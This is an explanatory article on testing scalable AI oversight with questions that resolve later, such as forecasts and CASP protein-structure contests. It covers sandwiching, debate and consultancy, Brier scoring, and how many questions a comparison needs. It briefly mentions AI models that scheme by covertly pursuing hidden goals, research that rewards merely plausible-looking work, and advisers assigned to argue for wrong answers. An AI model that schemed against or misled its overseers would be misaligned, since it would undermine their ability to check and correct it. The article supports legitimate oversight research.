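# Forecasts and other delayed-resolution tasks as tests of AI oversight

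## What is a delayed-resolution test of oversight, and why use one?

A delayed-resolution test of oversight is an experiment in which a person judges a question with an AI system's help before anyone knows the answer, which later events then supply. The question may concern an interest rate, an election, or whether a second laboratory will replicate a result. The overseer is the person who makes the judgment, though a weaker AI model can also fill this role. The adviser is the AI system whose answers or arguments the overseer weighs. The outcome is what happens in the world, and the horizon is the time between the judgment and the outcome.

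Most experiments on AI oversight instead use questions whose answers human experts have already written down. The problem behind all these experiments helps explain why a researcher would give up a ready answer key and wait months for answers.

### The problem of scalable oversight

Developers train chat models partly by having people compare answers and then pushing the model towards the kind they preferred. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the problem of keeping supervision reliable once they can't. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

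*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a developer that uses AI agents to research whether its next model is safe. The agents deliver ten papers, each with evidence that the model is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. A reviewer could read all ten, find no mistakes and still be far too confident, because the papers may share an assumption that nobody has noticed. If that assumption is false, the evidence in all ten fails. The reviewer also cannot settle the question by putting the model somewhere it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Reviewer approval is a poor training signal for such work because it rewards papers that look right, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

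### Sandwiching, debate and consultancy

Researchers can't yet experiment with a system that outperforms every human at everything, so they need a stand-in. Ajeya Cotra proposed one called sandwiching in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues first tested it in 2022. The experimenter picks a task at which the model does better than typical people but worse than experts, so it is sandwiched between the two groups. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model using the oversight method being tested, without consulting the experts or reading anything they have written. The model has most of the knowledge the task needs, but can't be relied on to use it as the non-experts want. The experts take no part until the end, when they check how well the non-experts did.

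Everyone may be in the same position as the non-experts when dealing with later systems. Experts are available in the laboratory, but the aim is to find methods dependable enough to work without them.

In the first test, participants could chat with a language model while answering two sets of questions. One set was exam questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice collection, and the other was about stories of some 5,000 words that they had five minutes to read. On the exam questions, the participants alone and the model alone each scored 57%, and the participants with the model scored 75%. On the story questions, the participants alone scored 49%, the model alone 59%, and the participants with the model 77%. With better prompting, the model alone scored 66% on the exam questions and 67% on the story questions, still well below the participants with the model. Bowman and colleagues presented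 chatting with a model, which is about the simplest oversight method there is, as a baseline.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a more elaborate method called debate, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers and the overseer picks one. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so an honest adviser has the advantage even when the overseer knows much less than either adviser.

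In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer and the overseer questions the adviser. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and made the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. Overseers have generally done better with debate than with this form of consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tried open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use, because the overseer of a deployed model is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

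### What is wrong with an answer key

The first sandwiching experiment used the answer keys of its two question sets in place of experts, and this is still the usual practice. For instance, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored a new alternative to debate on three collections of expert-level questions with fixed answers. Answer keys are cheap and give a result the same day, but they limit what researchers can learn from an experiment, as a comparison with a question that has no key shows.

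Suppose on 1 November 2026 an overseer has to forecast whether the European Central Bank will lower its deposit rate, the interest it pays banks on overnight deposits, before 1 February 2027. The overseer thinks a cut is about 55% likely. The adviser says 80% and gives its reasons. Everyone will know the outcome within three months.

Experimenters who use an answer key know the answers from the start, and this knowledge affects how they design the test. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which the two advisers disagreed and at least one of them was right, a filter that nobody could apply to questions whose answers are still unknown. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every question, and Michael and colleagues did so after every debate. Both teams had practical reasons, and both acknowledged that real supervision may offer no such feedback. A subtler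 risk is that researchers who can see the scores may adjust a method until the scores look good, when they want a method that works the first time, with nobody above them to correct it.

The experimenters don't know the answer to the interest-rate question any more than the overseer does, so they can't filter the cases or drop hints. They can still run a debate or a consultancy. If they toss a coin to decide whether the adviser argues for "yes" or "no", the adviser will defend the wrong side about half the time, and no one will know at the time which cases those are.

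An answer key also requires questions on which informed people agree. Michael and colleagues took their questions from a set that most readers got wrong when given 45 seconds with the story and every reader got right when given unlimited time. This helps ensure that the key is correct, but it excludes questions that divide people who have studied the evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues expect such questions to come up all the time in safety research. The interest-rate question can be used even when economists are evenly split on whether a cut is coming, because people need to agree only on what would count as a cut.

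The answers to existing questions may also be available to look up. Bowman and colleagues conceded that multiple-choice questions like theirs are common on the web, so their model had already had some training on the task. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, argues that once any fixed set of questions and answers enters training data, a model can appear to reason when it is only recalling the answers.

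No one can look up a rate decision three months early, but an overseer can look up what other people expect. Those expectations reveal less than the outcome would, but they can still undermine the test. On a prediction market, for example, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a contract that pays one euro and sells for 70 cents implies a probability of roughly 70%. An overseer who copied that price might score fairly well without considering the adviser's argument at all. Experimenters therefore have to forbid such sources or give everyone the same ones.

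The most serious limit of a sandwiching experiment is that, by construction, the experts' evaluation is the best supervision available. If an adviser sees something the experts missed, its answer is scored as wrong, and so is the overseer's for believing it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial solution. Specialists who can't say which option is right can often say which options are definitely wrong, and enough of those verdicts yield an estimate of a model's accuracy, though the estimate still depends on what the specialists know.

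If an AI adviser is better than every economist at predicting what central banks will do, its record against actual outcomes will show it over enough questions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses outcomes to train forecasting models. It argues that an AI judge can pass on its own biases when it grades a prediction by rereading the material the model had, whereas whoever resolves the question later has information that did not exist when the model made the prediction.

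### What the outcome costs

Bowman and colleagues saw an advantage in using experts because they catch mistakes before those mistakes have consequences in the outside world. A delayed-resolution test lacks this advantage. The interest-rate question takes three months to resolve, and if the oversight method turns out to have a flaw, testing a corrected version takes another three. By then the developer may have replaced the adviser with a newer model. Experimenters can get more answers by posing hundreds of questions at once, but each round of testing still takes just as long.

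Another drawback is that chance affects the results. Suppose 80% was the best estimate anyone could have made on 1 November of the chance of a cut, and no cut comes. The adviser and the overseer who trusted it both look wrong, though neither made a mistake. A wrong answer to an exam question is evidence of a failure of knowledge or reasoning, but a wrong forecast may be bad luck. Only a long run of questions can distinguish bad luck from such a failure.

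Experimenters are also limited to questions that a public fact will resolve by a set date. They can ask whether the central bank will cut interest rates by the end of January, but not whether a cut would be wise. The reviewer's question about the ten papers can't be used either, because the event that would prove the reviewer wrong is the harm the review is meant to prevent. People disagree about how much this limit weakens the comparison with superhuman AI.

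### Kinds of question that resolve later

World events are the largest source of delayed-resolution tasks. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that wrote 1,499 varied forecasting questions and resolved them several months later, so a shortage of questions is less of an obstacle than when people had to write each one by hand. The usual human benchmark for such questions is the superforecaster, a person with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), however, the criteria differ between studies, and recent studies use the term for the combined forecast of a group of experts. A combined forecast is usually harder to beat than that of a typical member of the group, so "superforecaster level" can mean two different levels of accuracy.

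Replications are another source. A team repeats a published study with new data, and before the data arrive, others predict whether the original finding will hold up, sometimes by trading on a prediction market. People can also predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet, though they may have no earlier result to go on.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a quicker variant that uses research problems people solved after a model's training cutoff. Experimenters don't have to wait for the answers, and the answers can't be in the model's training data. However, the experimenters may have read the answers themselves, which brings back some of the problems that delayed resolution avoids.

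In structural biology, contest organisers ask teams to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. This is a borderline case because someone may already know the answer, but the important condition is that neither the predictors nor their advisers have access to it.

### Testing a forecaster and testing an overseer

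Any of these questions can be used in two different experiments. The first tests whether the adviser forecasts well. The experimenter records the adviser's 80%, waits until February and scores it. This requires no overseer. The second tests whether the overseer can tell when to believe the adviser. The experimenter records the overseer's 55%, shows the overseer the adviser's forecast and argument, records the overseer's new figure, and compares the overseer's two figures with the outcome. Any improvement from the first figure to the second is the gain from advice.

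A good result in the first experiment can be mistaken for a good result in the second. An overseer who always agrees with an excellent adviser will score very well without overseeing anything. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of something similar when they reanalysed data from the first sandwiching experiment. On the exam questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This is consistent with people answering for themselves when they know the answer and deferring to the model when they don't. That strategy can beat both the person and the model working alone, even if the person never catches a model error, but its advantage shrinks as models come to know whatever the person knows.

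So the result to beat is plain deference, and a little arithmetic shows how demanding that is. Say the adviser is right on a share $p$ of yes-or-no questions. The overseer rejects its right answers at a rate $f$ and its wrong answers at a rate $r$. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question means giving the right one, so the overseer's accuracy is

$$p(1-f) + (1-p)\,r.$$

Always deferring gives an accuracy of $p$. The overseer does better than that only if $(1-p)\,r > p f$, or, when $f$ is above zero,

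$$\frac{r}{f} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Recchia and colleagues ran one of their studies on questions that their model answered correctly 75% of the time. To improve on accepting every answer, an overseer of that model must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the model is right 90% of the time, the overseer must be more than nine times as likely. As models improve, overseers therefore have to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones to add anything, and an overseer whose score rises may only be deferring to a better model.

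Unlike an answer to an exam question, a good forecast can turn out wrong by chance, and no overseer could have picked out the adviser's unlucky forecasts in advance. If the adviser has already made the best possible use of all the available evidence, no overseer can expect to do better than deferring to it, so failing to do better isn't evidence of poor oversight. The test is informative only when the adviser makes mistakes that the evidence could expose, which is one reason to have the adviser argue for an assigned side.

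*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) goes further and argues that the overseer's accuracy is the wrong measure for alignment. If the purpose is to train advisers to be honest, the measure should be whether an adviser does better with the overseer by arguing for the truth than by arguing against it. Delayed outcomes can be used to test this too. In the interest-rate case, one adviser argues for a cut and another argues against it, each before a different overseer. In February the experimenters learn which adviser was right, and over many such questions they can see whether the adviser arguing for the truth tended to shift its overseer's view more.

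## How is a judgment scored when the outcome is partly chance?

Whether or not the European Central Bank cuts its deposit rate by February, the outcome won't prove the overseer's 55% or the adviser's 80% right or wrong. Experimenters need a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a score, and that rewards people for reporting the probability they believe.

### The Brier score

The usual rule is the Brier score. If $q$ is the stated probability and $x$ is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score on one question is $(q-x)^2$. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. If the bank cuts its rate, the overseer's forecast of 55% scores $(0.55-1)^2 = 0.2025$ and the adviser's forecast of 80% scores 0.04. If it doesn't, the overseer scores 0.3025 and the adviser 0.64. A person who answers 50% to every question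 scores 0.25 whatever happens. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that regularly puts new questions to AI models and people, therefore treats 0.25 as the mark of an uninformed forecast.

Papers use different conventions for squared-error scores. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, notes that tournaments usually double the squared error, and MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, puts a minus sign in front so that higher scores are better.

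Scoring a forecast by its plain distance from the outcome rewards exaggeration, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Suppose an overseer believes a cut is 70% likely. If they say 70%, they expect a distance of $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. If they say 100%, they expect a distance of only 0.3, which is a better score.

Squaring the distance removes this temptation. Let $p$ now stand for the true probability of the event, meaning the best estimate anyone could make from the evidence available at the time. With probability $p$ the score is $(1-q)^2$, and otherwise it is $q^2$, so the expected score is

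$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. Forecasters don't know $p$, but the same algebra holds with their own belief in its place, so they expect the best score from stating that belief. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Brier was in 1950 the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play".

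The second term, $p(1-p)$, is error that no overseer could remove, which Aldous calls "irreducible randomness". It is largest for a toss-up, at 0.25, and falls to 0.21 when $p$ is 70% and to about 0.05 when $p$ is 95%. If 70% was the best available estimate, an overseer who says 70% will score 0.21 on average, and one who says 60% will score 0.22. The ten-point mistake adds only 0.01 to the 0.21 that comes from chance, so comparing overseers takes many questions.

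Reporting honest probabilities is the best strategy only if the reward rises linearly with the score, which it doesn't when there is a prize for first place. MacKay was leading a football prediction tournament in the mathematics department at York with a few games to go when he replaced his calculated probabilities with more cautious ones to protect his lead. People in second or third place are tempted instead to gamble on extreme forecasts. Experimenters who want honest forecasts from overseers should pay each of them by score, without a prize for the winner.

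The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite penalty.

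### Calibration and discrimination

An average Brier score combines two skills. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Suppose an overseer has made ten forecasts, using only two different figures:

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Share that happened | Sum of squared errors |
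|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 1.40 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| All | 10 | 4 | 40% | 2.20 |

The Brier score is 2.20 divided by 10, or 0.22. It splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

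Here $N$ is the number of forecasts and $\bar{o}$ is the share of all the forecast events that happened. Group $k$ contains the $n_k$ forecasts that gave a probability of $f_k$, and $o_k$ is the share of those events that happened. Uncertainty is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, the score of someone who said 40% every time. Both groups' shares differ from the overall 40% by 0.2, so discrimination is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, which lowers the score. The 20% forecasts were calibrated, but the 80% forecasts, which were half the total, were 0.2 too high, so calibration error is $0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.02$. The total is $0.24 - 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.22$.

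Separating calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell one case from another, matters for oversight because advice can improve calibration alone. Only 29% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated resolved "yes". An overseer who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. If an adviser told them only the 29% figure and they gave that answer every time, they would score about 0.207. This improvement of 0.043 is several times the gain from correcting a ten-point error, yet the overseer would still know nothing about any particular question. To find out whether an adviser helps people judge cases, experimenters have to check whether discrimination rises.

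Bosse and colleagues ran this decomposition on several AI models. GPT-5 scored 0.149 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini scored 0.155. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated, with an error of 0.015 against 0.018, but GPT-5 scored better overall because its discrimination was higher, at 0.076 against 0.067.

Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that this method suits repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, better than a mixture of topics and time horizons. It also needs far more than ten forecasts. A perfectly calibrated overseer who makes five independent forecasts of 80% will see three or fewer come true about a quarter of the time, so the calibration error in the table may be due entirely to luck.

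### What one outcome says about one piece of advice

Suppose that, three months before the rate decision, an experimenter thinks the adviser's 80% and the overseer's 55% are equally likely to be the true probability of a cut. If a cut comes, the experimenter's confidence in the adviser's figure should rise from 50% to 59%, because a cut is more likely under that figure, by 0.80 to 0.55. If no cut comes, it should fall to 31%.

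Good advice will also often look harmful. Suppose the true probability of a cut is 70% and the adviser's argument moves the overseer's forecast from 55% to 70%. The overseer's score improves by 0.11 if the cut happens and worsens by 0.19 if it doesn't. The expected gain is 0.0225, but in 30% of such cases the overseer will score worse for having followed the advice.

### How many questions a comparison needs

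Imagine two overseers who answer the same questions, all with a true probability of 70%. One always says 70% and the other always says 60%. When the event happens, the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.16, so the better overseer is ahead by 0.07. When it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better overseer is behind by 0.13. The average advantage is

$$0.7 \times 0.07 - 0.3 \times 0.13 = 0.01,$$

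and its standard deviation from question to question is $0.20 \times \sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.092$, about nine times as large.

Researchers commonly ask for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the experiment would detect a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time, and would report a difference only 5% of the time if none existed. The standard formula gives

$$N \approx \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.092}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 660$$

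independent questions. The number depends on the square of the gap between the forecasts. If the second overseer were only five points off, the comparison would take about 2,640 questions, and if they were 20 points off it would take about 165.

With 100 questions, the better overseer would usually finish ahead, but the experiment would detect the ten-point difference only about a fifth of the time. MacKay calculates that, for events with a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who is ten points off has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, published in the forecasting platform Metaculus's journal, simulated questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments.

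*Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, from FutureSearch, the company where Bosse and colleagues work, gives a higher figure. It says that distinguishing a good forecaster from a great one takes 1,000 or more hard questions, but gives no calculation. The two figures are compatible. In the example above, 1,000 independent questions would be enough to detect a gap of about eight points instead of ten, and the gap between good and great forecasters may well be smaller than that.

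Mistakes in recording outcomes also increase the number of questions needed. Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 of their automated resolutions, who found that two were reversed and two more were for questions that should have been discarded. If each outcome in the example has a 2% chance of being recorded wrongly, the average advantage shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0084, and the number of questions needed rises from 660 to about 950.

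Experimenters can't save time by scoring questions as they resolve, because a question such as "Will this happen before 2034?" can resolve early only as "yes". Metaculus gives the example of 100 ten-year questions, each with a 20% chance of a "yes". After a year, about two have resolved, both as "yes", and a forecaster who said 50% to everything has a better score than one who correctly said 20%. Experimenters can avoid this by leaving each question out of the results until its scheduled date, even if it resolves early.

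### Correlated questions

All these numbers hold only if the questions are independent, and real question sets rarely are. Karger and colleagues give the example of a record high for the American stock market, which has little to do with a Spanish World Cup win but a great deal to do with a recession. A researcher who needs hundreds of questions quickly will be tempted to write many about one election or one war, and a single surprise can then decide most of them.

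Suppose the questions come in groups of $m$, each group about one event, and that any two outcomes in a group have a correlation of $\rho$. In the example of the two overseers, the difference in score depends only on whether the event happens, so the differences have the same correlation. The required number of questions grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With ten questions per election and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the experiment needs about 2,440 questions instead of 660, spread over 244 elections. If the ten outcomes always went the same way, it would need 6,600 questions, because each election would count as only one independent question. Adding questions about the same election soon stops helping, because at a correlation of 0.3 any number of them is worth at most 3.3 independent ones.

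When Metaculus compared AI forecasting bots with professional forecasters in 2024, some of its questions were correlated. It asked, for instance, whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox by the same date. Metaculus gives correlated questions less weight. Each question in a group of three logically related ones counts as half a question, and a group of 64, one for each team that might win a basketball championship, counts as about six questions in total. Metaculus concedes that reasonable people would choose different weights. The weighting changed its rankings substantially. One bot rose from 13th to 6th, partly because three questions about geomagnetic storms that it had got badly wrong counted for less, and another fell from 18th to 36th even though it had answered more than 100 questions.

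Adding overseers gives a better estimate of what overseers typically say about a set of questions, but it doesn't reduce the luck in the outcomes. If 100 people each judge the same ten questions, the experimenter has 1,000 judgments but only ten outcomes. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the error. A common remedy is to resample whole questions when estimating the margin of error, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for paraphrases of a question. Forecasts may require resampling whole events, such as elections or wars, rather than single questions.

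### Sharing the luck

The figure of 660 assumes that both overseers answer the same questions. When a surprising outcome hurts both scores, most of the effect cancels in the difference between them, and $p(1-p)$ drops out of the expected difference. If the overseers answered separate questions, each would need about 3,300 even if every question were equally hard, and more if difficulty varied.

Bosse and colleagues' results show how much this helps. They tested whether Gemini 3 Pro forecasts better when first given research and forecasts on smaller sub-questions. On 500 questions, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The margins of error overlap heavily, at 0.122 to 0.161 without the sub-questions and 0.115 to 0.149 with them. But when the researchers repeatedly redrew the questions at random, the sub-question method scored better in 94.4% of the draws. If each method had been tested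 on a separate set of questions, with the same margins of error, the figure would have been only about 75%. The researchers call the improvement significant in their abstract, although 94.4% is below the 97.5% that Metaculus requires in the same kind of test.

To measure the gain from advice, experimenters compare an overseer's forecasts on the same question before and after the advice, so here too the same luck affects both scores. Comparing debate with consultancy is harder, because someone who has judged a question under one method can't judge it afresh under the other. Experimenters can instead give the same questions to two groups of people, one for each method.

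When overseers can't all answer the same questions, perhaps because they join at different times, experimenters can subtract a reference forecast's score from each overseer's score on each question. If an overseer says 80% when the true probability is 70%, the standard deviation of their score is about 0.27. Measured against a reference forecast of 70%, it is about 0.09, so an average over a ninth as many questions is equally precise. The reference has to be strong, such as a market price or the median of several superforecasters. A constant forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so subtracting it removes none of the variation due to chance. Experimenters must also hide the reference from the overseers, like any other forecast they could copy.

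ForecastBench uses a version of this idea to compare forecasters who answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that, for questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench estimates each question's difficulty from the market's own Brier score. Forecasters then lose less for doing badly on hard questions and gain less for doing well on easy ones.

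### Choosing the best of many

Chance distorts results more when researchers test many methods and keep the winner. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions with 300 forecasters, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate forecasters never won. Their forecasts were all close to the true probabilities, so they got about the same score. The less accurate forecasters' scores varied more, and a few scored better because their errors happened to lean towards what occurred.

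The effect weakened when Aldous made every forecaster in his model less accurate. He also notes that real forecasters share evidence and tend to err in the same direction, which the model leaves out. Even so, a laboratory that tries 30 oversight methods on the same 100 questions and adopts the one with the best score has good reason to doubt its choice. Metaculus planned to avoid this problem by picking its best bots on one set of questions, then making a single comparison between their median forecast and the professionals' on a separate set.

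### Reading the Brier Index

A Brier score is hard to interpret because it is a squared quantity. In March 2026 ForecastBench adopted a new headline figure, the Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues define as

$$\left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right) \times 100\%.$$

A higher index is better. Perfect foresight gives 100%, answering 50% to everything gives 50%, and complete confidence in the wrong answer every time gives 0%. Someone who gave 70% to every event that happened and 30% to every event that didn't would get an index of 70%. An index of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of the forecasts were right. A forecaster who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would be on the right side of 50% every time but have an index of only 51%.

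A ten-point gain on the index corresponds to a smaller drop in Brier score at higher index values. Going from 50% to 60% cuts the Brier score by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16, while going from 70% to 80% cuts it by only 0.05, from 0.09 to 0.04. ForecastBench also adjusts its scores for difficulty, so converting a raw Brier score from another study to the index doesn't give a comparable figure.

The index is not a proper scoring rule. Kučinskas and colleagues originally claimed it was, but withdrew the claim on 5 March 2026 after two readers objected. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so it rewards forecasts more extreme than the forecaster believes. The distortion is small with ten independent questions, and it doesn't change ForecastBench's rankings, because the benchmark averages scores before converting them to the index. An experimenter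 should still pay overseers by their Brier scores and use the index only to report results.

An index of 50% is a low bar. On questions from prediction markets, a more demanding one is the index a forecaster would get by submitting the market price. *The copier line*, a forum post that analyses 423,396 resolved forecasts from ForecastBench, calculates that index as 70.93. Of the 527 entries it examined, 442 did significantly worse.

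## What do blind prediction contests in structural biology show?

Structural biologists have run a delayed-resolution test called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and much of what it does depends on that shape. Measuring the shape in a laboratory is expensive, so many research groups try to compute it from the amino acid sequence. CASP tests their methods on structures that nobody has published yet.

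Luck matters less in these contests than in forecasting, because a second laboratory measuring the same protein should find much the same shape. A prediction that disagrees badly with the measurement is therefore usually a mistake.

### How a round works

The organisers first ask laboratories for targets, which are structures the laboratories expect to finish soon. For the 2026 round, CASP required laboratories to keep their data out of papers, preprints, conference material and the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive, until the prediction phase ended. The organisers published the sequences, and entrants had a limited time to submit predicted structures. The laboratories had to hand over their measured structures by 1 September so the organisers could compute how closely each entry matched them.

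Independent assessors then interpret the numerical results. CASP (2026) bars them from entering the parts of the contest they assess and tells entrants not to contact them directly. They work from anonymised results, as Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*. According to *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, the report on the seventh round, independent assessment keeps the organisers' biases out of the outcome. The assessors may add new measures after the entries are in, which a stricter experiment would not allow. Where possible, they also apply the previous round's measures so that readers can see what difference the change made.

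The 2024 round, CASP16, drew more than 128,000 entries from 110 research groups on 101 targets (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*).

### The jumps and the plateau

In 2018 entrants got the overall fold of most proteins right for the first time. The first version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold won that round, as Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* recounts. In 2020 AlphaFold2 produced many structures about as accurate as measured ones. CASP scores how closely a predicted backbone matches the measured one on a scale from 0 to 100, and the best entry for a typical target that year scored above 90. In 2022 predictions of complexes, which are several proteins bound together, also became much more accurate.

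These jumps are good evidence of new ability because the entrants couldn't have adjusted their methods to fit the answers. The contest's 2024 results also contradicted some researchers' announcements that deep learning had solved the structures of RNA and DNA. Deep learning usually did no better on them than older methods, and both failed badly when no similar structure was already available.

Progress on single proteins almost stopped in 2024, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the likely reason is that there was little measurable improvement left to make. A predicted structure can't be expected to match a measured one more closely than the measurement error allows. Predictions of protein complexes probably still have room for improvement, since the typical best entry scored about 0.8 out of 1 for the contacts between proteins. Part of the small gain since 2022 may have come from easier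 targets. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. A flat score can therefore mean either that the predictors have stopped improving or that the measured structures aren't precise enough to show improvement.

Oversight experiments will have the same problem if an adviser becomes more reliable than the people who record the outcomes. CASP can settle some disagreements by checking the laboratories' raw data, but an ordinary sandwiching experiment has no such check on its experts. In 2024 an assessor compared how well predicted and measured structures fitted the raw data, and suggested improvements to three of the laboratories' structures. Cong also warned in *Analysis and evaluation of CASP16 protein monomer predictions* that the quality of the measured structures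 needs checking.

For the 2026 round, CASP17, the organisers concentrated on problems that deep learning still handles poorly, such as antibodies bound to their targets. The conference opened in Rome on 30 November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin placed first in several categories, including single proteins, complexes and accuracy estimation. Their information comes from the supercomputer centre, and they give ranks without scores. Ranks only compare the team with other entrants, so they don't show whether the field as a whole has moved past the plateau.

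The team's method generates candidate structures with several prediction programs and then chooses among them. Its success therefore depended partly on how well it judged predictions, an ability CASP also tests separately.

### Rating a structure before the true one arrives

Entrants in CASP's accuracy-estimation category are its closest counterpart to overseers. They rate how close structures predicted by others are to the true structure, which they haven't seen. The leading estimators are computer programs, so their work is more like oversight by a weaker model than oversight by a person.

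Fadini, Studer and Read (2025), in *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, describe three tasks for estimators and a fourth assessment in which predictors rated their own work:

| Task | What entrants submitted | How the assessors scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole complexes | A rating for the overall shape and another for the interfaces where proteins meet | Correlation with true accuracy, ability to separate good structures from bad, and loss |
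| Interface details | Ratings for individual amino acids at the predicted interfaces | Correlation, and ability to separate real interface positions from false ones |
| Selection | The five best structures from a pool of up to 8,040 | Shortfall from the true best five |
| Self-assessment | The predictors' confidence in each part of their own structures | Typical gap between predicted and actual accuracy |

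Loss is the difference in accuracy between the structure an estimator ranked first and the best one available. If the top-ranked structure scores 0.80 and the best scores 0.85, the loss is 0.05. The self-assessment score works like the Brier score, except that the assessors take the square root of the average. A predictor whose figures are all too high does badly on either score, even if the figures are in the right order.

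Loss compares a structure only with the others available. If all of them are bad, an estimator that picks the least bad has a loss of zero without warning anyone to reject them all. The assessors also left out targets with no reasonably accurate entry, which removed three of the 41 complexes from the ranking for overall shape and two from the rankings for interfaces. An overseer would most need to reject every entry in those cases, but nobody could have identified them with certainty before the true structures were known.

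The ranking of estimators of whole complexes has another flaw as a model for oversight experiments. For each target and measure, the assessors calculated how many standard deviations an estimator was above the average entrant, replaced negative values with zero, and added up the results:

$$\sum_{\text{targets}} \max\left(0, \frac{\text{estimator's result} - \text{average result}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right).$$

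An estimator that is 0.5 above average on each of two targets gets 1.0. One that is 1.5 above average on the first and 1.5 below on the second gets 1.5, although it was only average overall, because the rule counts its below-average score as zero. This favours erratic estimators over steady ones, so an experimenter who wants cautious overseers shouldn't copy the rule.

There are also fewer independent tests than ratings. The estimators rated 13,640 structures, but these were all attempts at the same 41 complexes. A single unusual complex can therefore affect hundreds of ratings at once, just as one unusual election can affect many forecasts.

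### How well the ratings matched the truth

The selection task gives the clearest result. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report on 24 single-protein targets whose candidate structures varied widely in quality. They measured accuracy with LDDT, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a structure reproduces the distances between nearby atoms. The best independent estimators had a median loss of about 0.05. AlphaFold2 had generated all the candidates and assigned each a confidence score. Choosing by that score gave a median loss of about 0.02.

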